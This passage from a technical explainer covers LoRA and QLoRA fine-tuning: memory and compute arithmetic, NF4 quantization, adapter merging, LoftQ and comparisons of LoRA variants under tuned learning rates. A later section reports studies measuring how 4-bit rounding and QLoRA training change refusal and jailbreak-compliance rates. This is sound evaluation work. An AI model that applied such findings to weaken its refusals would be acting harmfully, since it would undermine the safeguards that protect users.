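| Attention output | 4,096 | 4,096 | 8,192 |
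| MLP gate | 4,096 | 14,336 | 18,432 |
| MLP up | 4,096 | 14,336 | 18,432 |
| MLP down | 14,336 | 4,096 | 18,432 |
| Whole layer | | | 81,920 |

Across the model's 32 layers, the adapter has 2.6 million parameters at rank 1. At rank 16 it has 41.9 million, about 0.5% of the model's 8 billion. Two-thirds of the adapter's parameters are in the MLP, where the matrices are largest.

The frozen weights take 2 bytes each, or 16 GB. The 42 million adapter parameters need the full 16 bytes each, which adds 0.7 GB. The total is 16.7 GB, less than one-seventh of the 128 GB for full fine-tuning. Even at rank 256, the adapter would take only 10.7 GB. For Llama-3.1-70B, *LoRAFusion* (Zhu, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives 1,120 GB for full fine-tuning and 142 GB for LoRA at rank 16.

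LoRA saves much less activation memory. The gradient for $A$ depends on the layer's input $x$, so the program still has to keep that input or recompute it for every matrix with an adapter.

### Two-thirds of the operations

The saving in computation is much smaller. Thinking Machines count the multiply-adds for one token and a weight matrix with $N$ rows and $N$ columns:

| | Full fine-tuning | LoRA at rank $R$ |
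|---|---|---|
| Output, $Wx$ | $N^2$ | $N^2$ |
| Gradient for the input, $W^T\bar{y}$ | $N^2$ | $N^2$ |
| Gradient for the weights, $\bar{y}x^T$ | $N^2$ | none |
| Work on $A$ and $B$ | none | $6NR$ |
| Total | $3N^2$ | $2N^2 + 6NR$ |

$A$ and $B$ have $NR$ entries each and need the same three products as any trained matrix, so together they take $6NR$ multiply-adds. For $N$ = 4,096 and $R$ = 16, full fine-tuning takes 50.3 million multiply-adds and LoRA takes 33.9 million, 67% as many. At rank 256, LoRA takes 79% as many. Above rank $N/6$, about 680 here, LoRA would take more multiply-adds than full fine-tuning.

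LoRA saves a larger share of memory than of computation. Full fine-tuning stores 16 bytes for each parameter, 14 of which are needed only because the parameter is being trained, and LoRA avoids storing those 14 for over 99% of the parameters. It saves less computation because only one of the three large matrix products is needed solely to update the weights. LoRA still needs the other two, since the text has to pass forward through the whole frozen model and the gradient has to pass back through it to reach the adapters in the early layers.

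For the 10-million-token fine-tune of Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA lowers the operation count from 4.8 × 10¹⁷ to about 3.2 × 10¹⁷, which cuts the cost from $1.60 to about $1.10 at the same price per operation. The more important practical benefit is that the job now fits on one GPU.

Lower computation per token also doesn't guarantee lower total computation, because LoRA can need more training steps. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) compares LoRA with full fine-tuning on the small model Qwen3-0.6B, training each until it can solve problems of a set length. At rank 8, LoRA needed 1.56 times as many steps as full fine-tuning and used 0.95 times as much total computation. At rank 64, it needed 1.13 times as many steps and used 0.85 times as much computation. Each figure comes from a single run.

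### Fewer operations can still take longer

LoRA is sometimes slower than full fine-tuning. In *LoRA Is Slower Than You Think*, Ko (2025) timed the forward and backward passes of three models with 345 million to 1.5 billion parameters on an A100 GPU. For GPT2-xl, the largest, the two passes on four texts of 1,024 tokens took 437 milliseconds with LoRA and 343 with full fine-tuning. The two passes together took longer with LoRA for all three models at both text lengths tested. These times leave out the optimizer's update, which is much quicker with LoRA because it changes far fewer parameters.

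This happens because multiplying by the small matrix $A$ or $B$ requires the GPU to load or store a large block of activations but do little arithmetic on it, so the processors spend much of the time waiting for memory. Zhu and colleagues measured this on a single layer with a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. Adding a LoRA adapter to the frozen layer multiplied memory traffic by 2.64 and cut speed by about 40% in the forward pass and 36% in the backward pass. Ranks 16 and 32 were about equally slow, which is consistent with the slowdown coming from moving activations rather than from arithmetic.

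Zhu and colleagues compared LoRA with a frozen layer, which does less work than full fine-tuning, but their timings also allow a rough comparison with full fine-tuning. In the LoRA layer, the product with the frozen matrix took 59% of the time in the forward pass and 60% in the backward pass. If each large matrix product takes one unit of time, the LoRA layer takes about 3.4 units in total and full fine-tuning takes 3, so the overhead cancels the saving. Zhu and colleagues' software combines the small operations so that the GPU loads the activations fewer times. It ran 1.27 times as fast on average, which would reduce the LoRA layer's time to about 2.6 units.

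LoRA's relative speed improves with model size, because the work in the large products grows with the square of the matrix's width, while the overhead grows only in proportion to the width. On GPT-3, whose matrices are three times as wide, Hu and colleagues processed 43.1 tokens per second on each GPU with LoRA and 32.5 with full fine-tuning. LoRA therefore took 25% less time per token, not far from the one-third expected from the operation count. Training across many GPUs also helps LoRA, as He and colleagues point out, because the GPUs have far fewer gradients to exchange.

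At any ordinary rank, LoRA reduces the total number of operations in training. It adds the work on $A$ and $B$ but skips a much larger product for every frozen matrix. He and colleagues also write that LoRA adds operations in training, which describes the running time on a single GPU better than it describes the operation count.

### Merging the adapter into the weights

After training, a developer can compute $W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$ once for each matrix and save the result. The merged model has the same shape and size as the original and runs just as fast. This was one of LoRA's main advantages over an earlier method that inserted small extra layers into the network. Those layers have to run in sequence with the rest, and in Hu and colleagues' tests on GPT-2 Medium, they made a forward pass on a single short text 20% to 30% slower.

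Merging changes what the model computes only through rounding, which can erase a very small correction when the merged weights are stored in 16 bits. An unmerged adapter avoids this because its output is added to activations rather than to the stored weights.

An unmerged adapter is also easy to remove. Hugging Face's *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning* describes functions that load, switch and delete adapters on a model in memory. Deleting the adapter restores the original model exactly. After full fine-tuning, a developer can recover the original model only by loading a separate copy of the old weights.

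### Many adapters on one base model

A rank-16 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B takes up 84 MB at 16 bits per number. A hundred of them plus the base model take about 24 GB, while a hundred fully fine-tuned copies would take 1.6 TB. A company can therefore store a separate adapter for each customer or task.

GPUs are efficient when they process many requests in one batch, but models with different LoRA adapters merged into them have different weights and can't share a batch. *S-LoRA* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) therefore keeps the adapters separate. It multiplies the whole batch by the frozen weights in one operation, then adds the correction from each request's adapter. It stores all the adapters in the computer's main memory and copies them to the GPU as needed.

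On one A100 running Llama-7B with rank-8 adapters, the system handled 8.05 requests per second with 5 adapters and 7.61 with 2,000. Five merged copies running side by side handled 2.04 requests per second, and a hundred copies didn't fit in memory. Sheng and colleagues also tried merging one adapter at a time and switching between them. This was faster with one adapter but slower with more than two, because switching left the GPU partly idle.

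Using more adapters at once does slow serving. In the test where speed stayed nearly constant up to 2,000 adapters, most were idle at any moment because only a limited number of requests are in progress at once. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LoRazor*, varied the number in use within batches of 256 requests. They used vLLM, an open-source serving program that lets each request specify its adapter. Going from 8 to 128 different adapters in the batch raised the time for each generated token from 22 to 49 milliseconds for Llama-3.2-3B, and from 36 to 80 for Mistral-7B. Part of the slowdown was avoidable, because vLLM reserved GPU work for the whole batch for every adapter, however few requests used it.

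Li and colleagues also tried switching off the adapter partway through an answer. In one test on medical questions, they used it to process the question and generate the first token, then left the rest to the base model. Accuracy fell by only 0.63 percentage points. The drop may have been small because the base model continued from text and stored activations that the adapter had already shaped. Accuracy fell much more on school mathematics and science questions. A provider that served adapters this way would be running a slightly different model from the one the developer had tested.

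Adapters can also share a frozen base model during training. *ALTO* (2026) describes a system that trains several adapters at once, using one pass through the base model for all of them. This is useful when a developer is searching for good settings by training many adapters on the same data with different learning rates or ranks. Full fine-tuning runs can't share this work because their weights diverge from the first step.

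### What LoRA leaves unchanged

Hu and colleagues adapted only attention matrices, and in most experiments only the query and value matrices. They left the MLP frozen, partly for simplicity. Hugging Face's library still adapts the query and value matrices by default, but a setting extends LoRA to all the linear layers. Experiments on how much each method can learn are needed to show which choice works better.

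Even when LoRA covers all seven matrices in every layer, it normally leaves some weights unchanged. Most of these are in the embedding table, which turns each token into a vector, and the output layer, which turns the final vector into a score for every token. In Llama-3.1-8B, each has about 525 million weights, and together they make up 13% of the model. The normalisation weights, which rescale the vectors between the other operations, also stay frozen, but there are only about 270,000 of them.

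A frozen embedding table is a problem when a developer adds new tokens, such as markers for a new chat template, because their vectors start out untrained and an adapter elsewhere in the model can't change them. Hugging Face's library therefore has a setting that trains chosen parts of the model in full alongside the adapter and saves them with it. Published counts of adapter parameters can also differ in which layers they include. Thinking Machines lists 0.70 billion parameters for rank 256 on all layers of Llama-3.1-8B. Adapters on the seven matrices in each layer account for 0.67 billion, and an adapter on the output layer would make up the difference.

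Hu and colleagues note that LoRA could make roughly the same range of changes as full fine-tuning if it used a high enough rank on every matrix and the bias terms were also trained. Training would still follow a different path, because a step on $B$ and $A$ changes their product differently from a step on $W$. At ordinary settings, a comparison between LoRA and full fine-tuning varies the rank of the change, the path of training and the set of weights that can change at the same time.

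## QLoRA: training on top of a model stored in 4 bits

With LoRA, frozen weights account for 16 GB of the 16.7 GB that Llama-3.1-8B needs before activations. Training never changes these weights, so they don't need enough precision to record small updates. In *QLoRA*, Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023) stored the frozen weights in about 4 bits each instead of 16 and trained an ordinary LoRA adapter on top. This reduces the total for Llama-3.1-8B to roughly 6 GB.

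### Rounding weights to sixteen values

Four bits can distinguish only 16 values, so QLoRA must round each weight to one of them. If one set of values had to cover a whole matrix, a single very large weight would force them far apart. QLoRA therefore divides each matrix into blocks of 64 weights and gives each block its own scale, the largest absolute value in the block. It divides each weight by its block's scale, which puts the result between −1 and 1, and rounds the result to the nearest of 16 fixed values. It then stores one scale per block and, for each weight, a 4-bit number that identifies the chosen value.

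Dettmers and colleagues call their set of values 4-bit NormalFloat, or NF4. To three decimals, the values are

$$-1,\ -0.696,\ -0.525,\ -0.395,\ -0.284,\ -0.185,\ -0.091,\ 0,$$
$$0.080,\ 0.161,\ 0.246,\ 0.338,\ 0.441,\ 0.563,\ 0.723,\ 1$$

NF4's values lie closer together near zero because most weights are near zero. The weights of a trained network roughly follow a normal distribution, and NF4 divides that distribution so that about the same number of weights should round to each value. The shares are less equal in practice, because the largest weight in a block is usually so far from zero that dividing the block by it pushes the other weights towards zero. NF4 still works better than evenly spaced values. Across models from 125 million to 13 billion parameters, Dettmers and colleagues measured a mean perplexity (a measure of next-token error) of 27.4 with NF4 and 34.3 with 4-bit integers,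 which are evenly spaced.

Here are five weights from an invented block whose largest absolute value is 0.080:

| Original weight | Divided by 0.080 | Nearest NF4 value | Restored weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.030 | 0.375 | 0.338 | 0.0270 | −0.0030 |
| −0.012 | −0.150 | −0.185 | −0.0148 | −0.0028 |
| 0.002 | 0.025 | 0 | 0 | −0.0020 |
| 0.056 | 0.700 | 0.723 | 0.0578 | +0.0018 |
| −0.080 | −1 | −1 | −0.0800 | 0 |

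If the block had also contained a weight of 0.8, the scale would have been ten times larger and the first three weights would all have become zero. Because each block holds only 64 weights, one large weight can reduce the precision of at most 63 others.

These errors are large compared with the changes fine-tuning makes. At a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, a weight would need about 150 steps in the same direction to move by 0.003.

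### From 4.5 bits per weight to 4.13

Each block also has to store its scale. A 32-bit scale shared by 64 weights adds half a bit to each:

$$4 + \frac{32}{64} = 4.5 \text{ bits per weight}$$

Double quantization reduces this overhead by rounding the scales too. The program takes 256 scales at a time, subtracts their mean (they are all positive) and stores each as an 8-bit number. Each group of 256 then needs one 32-bit scale of its own:

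$$4 + \frac{8}{64} + \frac{32}{64 \times 256} \approx 4.13 \text{ bits per weight}$$

This second rounding saves about 0.3 GB for an 8B model and 3 GB for a 65B model. Dettmers and colleagues found no loss of accuracy from it.

### One QLoRA training step

QLoRA stores weights in 4 bits but calculates with 16. When an input reaches a weight matrix, the program expands that matrix to bfloat16, multiplies and then discards the expanded copy. If $\hat{W}$ is the expanded matrix, the output is

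$$y = \hat{W}x + \frac{\alpha}{r}B(Ax)$$

This is the LoRA formula with the rounded weights in place of the originals. The program expands the matrix again for the backward pass. As in ordinary LoRA, it computes weight gradients only for $A$ and $B$, which are stored in 16 bits. The rounded weights never change, so training doesn't need a gradient for the rounding.

Because $B$ starts at zero, training begins from the rounded model rather than the original.

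QLoRA also includes paged optimizers, which keep a run from crashing when a batch with an unusually long text briefly needs more memory than the GPU has. When this happens, a paged optimizer moves Adam's running averages to the computer's main memory and brings them back for the next update. Dettmers and colleagues relied on this to train a 33B model on a 24 GB GPU and a 65B model on a 48 GB one. They found that paged optimizers were as fast as ordinary ones for the 65B model at a batch size of 16, but didn't measure how much training slows down when long texts make paging frequent.

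### Six gigabytes for an 8B model

QLoRA software usually leaves the embedding table and the output layer at 16 bits. In Llama-3.1-8B, these hold 1.05 billion weights and take 2.1 GB. The other 7 billion weights take 3.6 GB at 4.13 bits each, so the base model takes 5.7 GB, compared with 4.1 GB if all its weights were stored at 4.13 bits. A rank-16 adapter with its gradients and optimizer state adds 0.7 GB. For Llama-3.1-70B, the same arithmetic gives a total of about 43 GB with QLoRA and 144 GB with 16-bit LoRA.

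In *QLoRA Fine-Tuning of Ministral LLM for Sequence-to-Function Protein Annotation*, Pavlyshenko and Pavlyshenko (2026) trained a small Ministral model to describe what a protein does from its amino-acid sequence. The model's 3.85 billion frozen weights took up 2.6 GB, or about 5.4 bits each rather than 4, presumably because some layers stayed at 16 bits.

QLoRA does not shrink activations, so total memory falls by a smaller proportion than the memory for the weights. *AQLoRA* (Islam, 2026) measured peak memory of 19.1 GiB with 16-bit LoRA and 10.0 GiB with QLoRA when fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B.

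Making the adapter smaller saves very little memory. In one 7B example from Dettmers and colleagues, the adapter's parameters took 26 MB and the 4-bit base model took 5,048 MB. They could therefore put adapters on every linear layer without using much more memory, and they found this necessary to match full fine-tuning on LLaMA 7B.

This table compares the three methods on Llama-3.1-8B, using 16 bytes for each trained parameter:

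| Memory before activations | Full fine-tuning | LoRA, rank 16 | QLoRA, rank 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen weights | none | 16 GB | 5.7 GB |
| Trained parameters, gradients and optimizer state | 128 GB | 0.7 GB | 0.7 GB |
| Total | 128 GB | 16.7 GB | 6.4 GB |

### Accuracy is close to that of 16-bit LoRA

Dettmers and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA models from 7B to 65B on two instruction datasets and tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. QLoRA averaged 53.1% and 16-bit LoRA 53.0%. But MMLU mostly tests knowledge from pre-training, and fine-tuning hardly changed the larger models' scores. The 65B model scored 63.4% before fine-tuning and 61.8% or 63.9% after QLoRA, depending on the dataset. The similar averages therefore show that the rounded models kept their knowledge, but they are weaker evidence that an adapter learns as well on rounded weights as on 16-bit weights.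 Dettmers and colleagues did not test whether QLoRA matches full fine-tuning at 33B and 65B, because the full fine-tuning runs would have cost too much.

Islam tested this more directly by training models on 170,000 commonsense questions and averaging their accuracy over eight test sets. Both methods used rank 8 and a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴.

| Model | 16-bit LoRA | QLoRA |
|---|---|---|
| phi-1.5 (1.4B) | 74.80% (1 run) | 74.69% (6 runs) |
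| Llama-3.2-1B | 73.1% (1 run) | 71.9% (3 runs) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 84.0% (3 runs) | 83.3% (3 runs) |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 87.3% (3 runs) | 87.0% (3 runs) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.0% (1 run) | 88.8% (3 runs) |

LoRA and QLoRA are indistinguishable on phi-1.5, since individual QLoRA runs ranged from 74.30% to 74.97%. But QLoRA scored lower on all five models, which suggests a small but real drop in score. The drop didn't appear on school mathematics problems, where Qwen2.5-7B scored 84.9% with QLoRA and 84.8% with LoRA, in one run each.

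The learning rate probably matters more than rounding the weights to 4 bits. When Islam raised the rank to 32 on Llama-3.2-1B without changing the learning rate, QLoRA's accuracy fell to 37%, about the level of guessing, while its loss on held-out data still looked normal. Islam didn't run 16-bit LoRA at that rank, so the result doesn't show whether the 4-bit weights contributed to the collapse.

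Rathor and Azzam (2026), in *How Small Can You Go?*, trained T5-small, a 60-million-parameter model, to turn questions into database queries. With a single random seed and rank 8 on the attention query and value matrices, QLoRA got 53.2% of the database queries exactly right and 16-bit LoRA got 53.4%. Over three seeds, QLoRA averaged 52.5% and LoRA 49.1%, but LoRA's scores ranged from 45.0% to 53.4%, so QLoRA's lead could easily be noise. Full fine-tuning averaged 70.3%.

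QLoRA used 62% less memory in this experiment, 0.60 GB instead of 1.59 GB. Rounding the weights to 4 bits can't explain most of that saving, because the whole model takes only 0.24 GB even at 32 bits per weight. The runs must have differed in some other way. The QLoRA runs probably recomputed activations instead of storing them, as many QLoRA setups do.

### Slower training

QLoRA trains more slowly than ordinary LoRA because it expands every 4-bit matrix in both the forward and the backward pass. In Islam's tests on a V100 GPU, 16-bit LoRA completed 17% to 42% more steps per second, depending on the model. In Rathor and Azzam's experiment on a T4 GPU, training took 442 seconds with QLoRA and 195 with LoRA, although recomputing activations may account for part of the difference. Expanding a matrix takes the same work however many tokens pass through it, so it should take up a smaller share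 of training time with larger batches.

Islam recovered some of the speed by leaving a fifth of the linear layers at 16 bits. This made training 4.8% faster on average and required up to 0.8 GiB of extra memory on models of up to 4B parameters. Islam chose the layers with the largest rounding errors, but choosing layers at random, with the same amount of memory, gave about the same accuracy.

If a model fits on the GPU at 16 bits, QLoRA therefore slows training without improving accuracy. It helps with models that don't fit. The weights of Qwen2.5-14B take up 27.5 GiB at 16 bits, too much for a 24 GB card, while Islam's QLoRA run peaked at 12.4 GiB.

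### Merging the adapter into the wrong weights

After QLoRA training, a developer has two versions of the base model, the original weights $W$ and the rounded weights $\hat{W}$. The adapter has only ever worked with the rounded ones. If $E = \hat{W} - W$ is the rounding error and $\Delta W$ is the adapter's correction, merging the adapter into the original weights gives

$$W + \Delta W = (\hat{W} + \Delta W) - E$$

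The merged model therefore differs from the trained one by the whole rounding error.

Rounding changed the weight of 0.030 to 0.027. If the best value for the new task is 0.031 and the adapter learns to add 0.004, three-quarters of that correction only makes up for the rounding. Adding the full 0.004 to the original weight gives 0.034, which is too high by 0.003.

A low-rank adapter can't cancel every rounding error like this, because the errors vary from weight to weight and together form a high-rank matrix. The merged model might score better than the trained one, since its weights are more precise. But the two models differ, so if a developer tests one and releases the other, the test results may not hold for the released model.

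Pavlyshenko and Pavlyshenko avoided the problem by keeping the adapter separate and attaching it to the same 4-bit model when using it. Another solution is to expand the rounded weights to 16 bits and merge the adapter into them. This preserves the trained model almost exactly, but the merged model is as large as the original.

Rounding the merged weights back to 4 bits can erase what the adapter learned. In the example block, the rounded value of 0.027 would have to rise by about 0.004 to round to the next value up, so a correction of 0.001 would disappear. *QA-LoRA* (Xu, Xie and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that avoids this by restricting the adapter to corrections that the quantized format can absorb. The paper reports that the adapter then merges into a quantized model without loss of accuracy.

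### LoftQ: a starting point closer to the original

QLoRA's adapter starts at zero and leaves the rounding error untouched. *LoftQ* (2023) describes a way to use the adapter to reduce that error before training begins. The program looks for a quantized matrix $Q$ and thin matrices $B$ and $A$ that together come as close as possible to the original weights:

$$\min_{Q,\,A,\,B} \; \lVert W - Q - BA \rVert$$

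It first rounds $W$ to get $Q$, then sets $BA$ to the best low-rank approximation of the remaining error $W - Q$. It then rounds $W - BA$ to get a new $Q$, and repeats these steps. Fine-tuning starts from the resulting $B$ and $A$.

The low rank limits how much this can help. If the rounding errors in a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix were independent random numbers, the best rank-16 matrix would remove less than 2% of their total squared size. Real errors have some structure, so the gain may be larger, and they are much bigger when weights have only 2 bits. *LoftQ* reports better results than QLoRA on a range of tasks, especially at very low precision such as 2 bits. Islam found no clear difference between QLoRA and a one-pass version of LoftQ at 4 bits. LoftQ averaged 74.84% on phi-1.5 and QLoRA averaged 74.69%, while both scored 87.0% on Phi-3-mini.

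### Rounding alone can change refusals

Task accuracy is a poor guide to whether a rounded model still refuses the same requests. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) tested this without any fine-tuning, by comparing the original 16-bit versions of Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B with 4-bit copies. The main copies used evenly spaced values in blocks of 64, a different format from NF4.

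Kaya used two main tests. In the first, each model received 562 harmful requests and had to continue from the first few tokens of a compliant reply. In the second, each model received 400 jailbreak prompts, written to get around refusals, and wrote the whole reply itself. Another language model labelled the answers.

Labels on individual prompts were unstable. Even 8-bit copies, which predicted text almost exactly as well as the originals, received a different label on 3% to 10% of prompts in the first test. These changes went in both directions and nearly cancelled out, so Kaya looked at changes in the overall compliance rate.

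The 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B continued into harmful content in 24.2% of cases, up from 18.0% for the original, but showed no significant change on the jailbreak prompts. The 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of the jailbreak prompts, down from 45.0% for the original, and its rate of continuing into harmful content didn't change. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change in either test.

Llama's 4-bit copy also refused 5.7 percentage points more of the harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks. It apparently reacted more strongly to the style of a prompt without getting better at recognising harm, so its lower compliance doesn't mean that rounding made it safer.

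A change like this could come from the particular pattern of rounding errors, or any disturbance of the same size could cause it. The 4-bit rounding error was substantial, at about 9% of the size of a typical weight matrix. To separate the two explanations, Kaya built 16-bit models with altered versions of the error. Some had the error at half or double strength, and one had its sign reversed. Six others had random errors of the same size as the original error, three made by shuffling the real errors within each block and three by drawing Gaussian noise.

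| Change to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, continuing a compliant reply | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit rounding | +0.7 points | −1.3 points |
| 4-bit rounding | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Half the 4-bit error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Twice the 4-bit error | +10.7 | −17.8 |
| 4-bit error with its sign reversed | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Random errors, average of six | +0.4 | −1.1 |

The random errors had almost no effect on average, while the real error had a larger effect when strengthened and apparently the opposite effect when reversed. This supports Kaya's conclusion that the particular pattern of errors matters. The evidence is weaker for Llama, because the three models with shuffled errors complied 4.8 points less often on average, almost half the change the real error caused. The effect of the reversed error also wasn't statistically significant on its own in either model.

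The size of the Qwen2.5 change is uncertain too. Kaya hand-labelled a sample of the first test's answers without seeing which model had written them, and estimated an increase of 19.4 points (95% interval 6.0 to 33.4). The language model had missed many answers that began to comply and then hit the 128-token limit.

Ordinary quality checks could easily miss such changes. With half the rounding error, Llama's next-token loss rose by only 0.005, but its rate of compliance with jailbreak prompts fell by 5.8 percentage points. The number of bits wasn't a reliable guide to how much behaviour would change either. AWQ, another 4-bit method, changed Qwen2.5-3B by a similar amount but not Llama, and a third format, Q4_K_M, changed neither model significantly.

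QLoRA training may therefore start from a model that already refuses somewhat differently from the original. Kaya's results don't show the direction or size of any difference for NF4, because the experiments didn't include bitsandbytes, the software that Dettmers and colleagues released for NF4. The results also don't show whether such a difference survives fine-tuning.

### QLoRA needs a 16-bit LoRA control

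Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Q-resafe*, did measure refusals after QLoRA training, and their figures look alarming. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-Instruct on ten harmless conversations and then tested them on harmful requests:

| Harmful compliance | Original 16-bit model | 8-bit QLoRA | 4-bit QLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.3% | 41.7% | 42.3% |
| Gemma-7B-Instruct | 9.2% | 37.1% | 39.4% |

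Chen and colleagues conclude that QLoRA reduces safety in exchange for usefulness and efficiency. But their baseline is the original chat model without fine-tuning, so the increase combines the effects of training and rounding. Ordinary 16-bit LoRA on harmless data can also weaken refusals, as the Alpaca example with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed.

The 8-bit results suggest that rounding to 4 bits contributed little to the increase in harmful compliance. Rounding errors are roughly one-sixteenth as large at 8 bits as at 4 bits, yet harmful compliance was only 0.6 points lower at 8 bits for Llama and 2.3 points lower for Gemma. Rounding may matter more below 4 bits, since Llama's harmful compliance rose to 67.3% at 3 bits and 82.0% at 2 bits.

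Chen and colleagues tested AWQ without fine-tuning and had a better baseline. Under the same sampling settings, the 4-bit Llama model complied with harmful requests 4.5 to 17.3 points more often than the 16-bit one. The 8-bit model also complied 3.4 to 15.9 points more often than the 16-bit one, which is surprising because 8-bit rounding errors are so small, and it disagrees with Kaya's 8-bit results. Without an explanation for the 8-bit result, it is hard to attribute the increase in compliance to rounding.

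These results are weak evidence of QLoRA's own effect on refusals without a 16-bit LoRA control, a model trained on the same data with the same rank, learning rate and number of steps. Comparing that model with the QLoRA model would show the effect of the 4-bit base. Testing the rounded model before training would show how much of the difference already existed. Each comparison would need several runs, because harmful compliance can vary by about 5 points between random seeds, nearly as much as the change Kaya found in Qwen2.5-3B.

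## LoRA variants, learning rates and fair comparison

Missing controls are also common in research on LoRA itself. Researchers have proposed dozens of variants, often reporting large gains over the original method. One variant, PiSSA, improved school mathematics results by around 10% in its original paper. When researchers later tuned the learning rate separately for each method, most of the differences shrank to a point or two.

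### What the variants change

Li, Lu and Liu (2026), in *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?*, and Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, describe most of the main variants. $B_0$ and $A_0$ are the starting values of $B$ and $A$:

| Method | Weights the model uses | Difference from LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | $W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$ | |
| rsLoRA | $W + \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{r}}BA$ | The scaling factor shrinks more slowly as rank rises |
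| LoRA+ | $W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$ | $B$ has a higher learning rate than $A$ |
| DoRA | $\mathrm{diag}(m)\,\mathcal{N}(W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA)$ | The length of each row trains separately from its direction |
| PiSSA | $W + \frac{\alpha}{r}(BA - B_0A_0)$ | $BA$ starts as the largest components of $W$ |
| MiLoRA | $W + \frac{\alpha}{r}(BA - B_0A_0)$ | $BA$ starts as the smallest components of $W$ |
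| Orthogonal fine-tuning (OFT) | $WR$ | A trained rotation $R$ replaces the added correction |

rsLoRA and LoRA+ are more alike than their formulas suggest. Thinking Machines showed that four settings (α, the starting size of $A$, and the learning rates of $A$ and $B$) affect training with Adam through only two combinations. One sets how fast the model's output changes at first, and the other sets how many steps $A$ needs to move well away from its starting values. At rank 16, rsLoRA's scaling factor is four times LoRA's. If a developer uses rsLoRA and divides the learning rate by four, training is the same as in ordinary LoRA with the original rate for $B$ and a quarter of it for $A$, apart from small effects of ε and weight decay. That is a version of LoRA+. Thinking Machines could not improve on the standard settings in their own experiments.

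In DoRA, $\mathcal{N}$ divides each row by its length, and $m$ holds the trained lengths. For example, the row (3, 4) has length 5 and direction (0.6, 0.8), so DoRA can make the whole row 10% larger by changing one number from 5 to 5.5. Some descriptions use columns instead of rows.

PiSSA and MiLoRA use the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of rank-1 pieces:

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^T$$

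The $u_i$ are mutually perpendicular unit vectors, as are the $v_i$, so the singular value $\sigma_i$ gives the size of each piece. PiSSA moves the $r$ largest pieces into $BA$ and freezes the rest, while MiLoRA does the same with the $r$ smallest. Neither method changes the model before training begins. MiLoRA is meant to protect existing knowledge by leaving the large pieces frozen, but its choice of pieces sets only the starting point, and training can then move $B$ and $A$ in any direction.

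OFT multiplies $W$ by an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths or the angles between them. This leaves the singular values of $W$ unchanged. Rotating 4,096 inputs together would take 8.4 million parameters, so OFT rotates small blocks of inputs separately. Blocks of 32 need about 63,000 parameters, nearly as many as LoRA at rank 8. A related method, HRA, builds the orthogonal matrix from a series of reflections.

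### The ranking changes with the learning rate

Lee and colleagues compared LoRA with nine variants, trying many learning rates for each. For Qwen3-0.6B, trained on 100,000 mathematics problems at rank 128, they report these accuracies for LoRA and PiSSA, averaged over three runs:

| Learning rate | LoRA | PiSSA |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 43.1% | 48.8% |
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 48.4% | 49.4% (best) |
| 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 49.6% (best) | 43.8% |
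| 6.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 47.1% | 34.4% |

PiSSA is 5.7 points better than the other method at a learning rate of 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ but 5.8 points worse at 2 × 10⁻⁴. At their own best rates, the two methods are 0.2 points apart. All ten methods finished within 0.84 points of each other.

Results were similar for other models and tasks, with gaps of at most about 1 to 2 points. Lee and colleagues tested all ten methods only on the two smallest models, Qwen3-0.6B and Gemma-3-1B. They compared LoRA with four variants on Llama-2-7B and 13B, using single runs. On the 13B model, the best and worst methods differed by 1.81 points, but no variant beat LoRA by more than 0.61. Small differences also depended on rank. On Gemma-3-1B, PiSSA was up to 1.67 points behind LoRA on mathematics at ranks up to 32, but slightly ahead at ranks 128 and 256.

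PiSSA probably needs a lower learning rate because the loss curves more sharply around its starting point. Plain gradient steps on the loss $(w-3)^2$ diverge at learning rates above 1, but on $10(w-3)^2$, which curves ten times as sharply, they diverge above 0.1. Lee and colleagues measured the sharpest curvature at the start of training and found it about ten times as high for PiSSA as for LoRA, which matches PiSSA's tenfold lower best rate. The match was looser for OLoRA and LoRA-GA, whose curvature was up to 100 times as high but whose best rates were only 18 times lower. The link between curvature and learning rate is only a rough guide here, because the theory assumes plain gradient steps and these runs used AdamW.

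Batch size matters too, mainly because it changes the best learning rate. On Gemma-3-1B, LoRA's best rate rose from 2 × 10⁻⁴ with batches of 16 to 1.1 × 10⁻³ with batches of 128, while its best accuracy stayed at about 20%. Giving two methods the same learning rate therefore doesn't make a comparison fair if their batch sizes differ.

He and colleagues reached the same conclusion in more than 3,000 experiments with 20 variants, most of which LoRA matched or beat with suitable settings. LoRA-One may be an exception. Lee and colleagues mention it but didn't test it, and its developers reported a gain of about 2% even after a learning-rate search.

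### Ten times the rate of full fine-tuning

Thinking Machines found the tenfold gap between the best learning rates for LoRA and full fine-tuning by training 14 Llama and Qwen models on an instruction dataset, using both methods at a range of rates. They fitted a formula that predicts the best rate from the model's family and width. LoRA's best rate was 9.8 times the best rate for full fine-tuning, whatever the width. They saw about the same ratio in RL.

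They had no adequate theory for this ratio. If LoRA at full rank is comparable to full fine-tuning, the ratio should be the model's width divided by 2α. With their α of 32, that would be 32 for a model of width 2,048 and 64 for a width of 4,096, but the observed ratio stayed near 10 for both small and large models.

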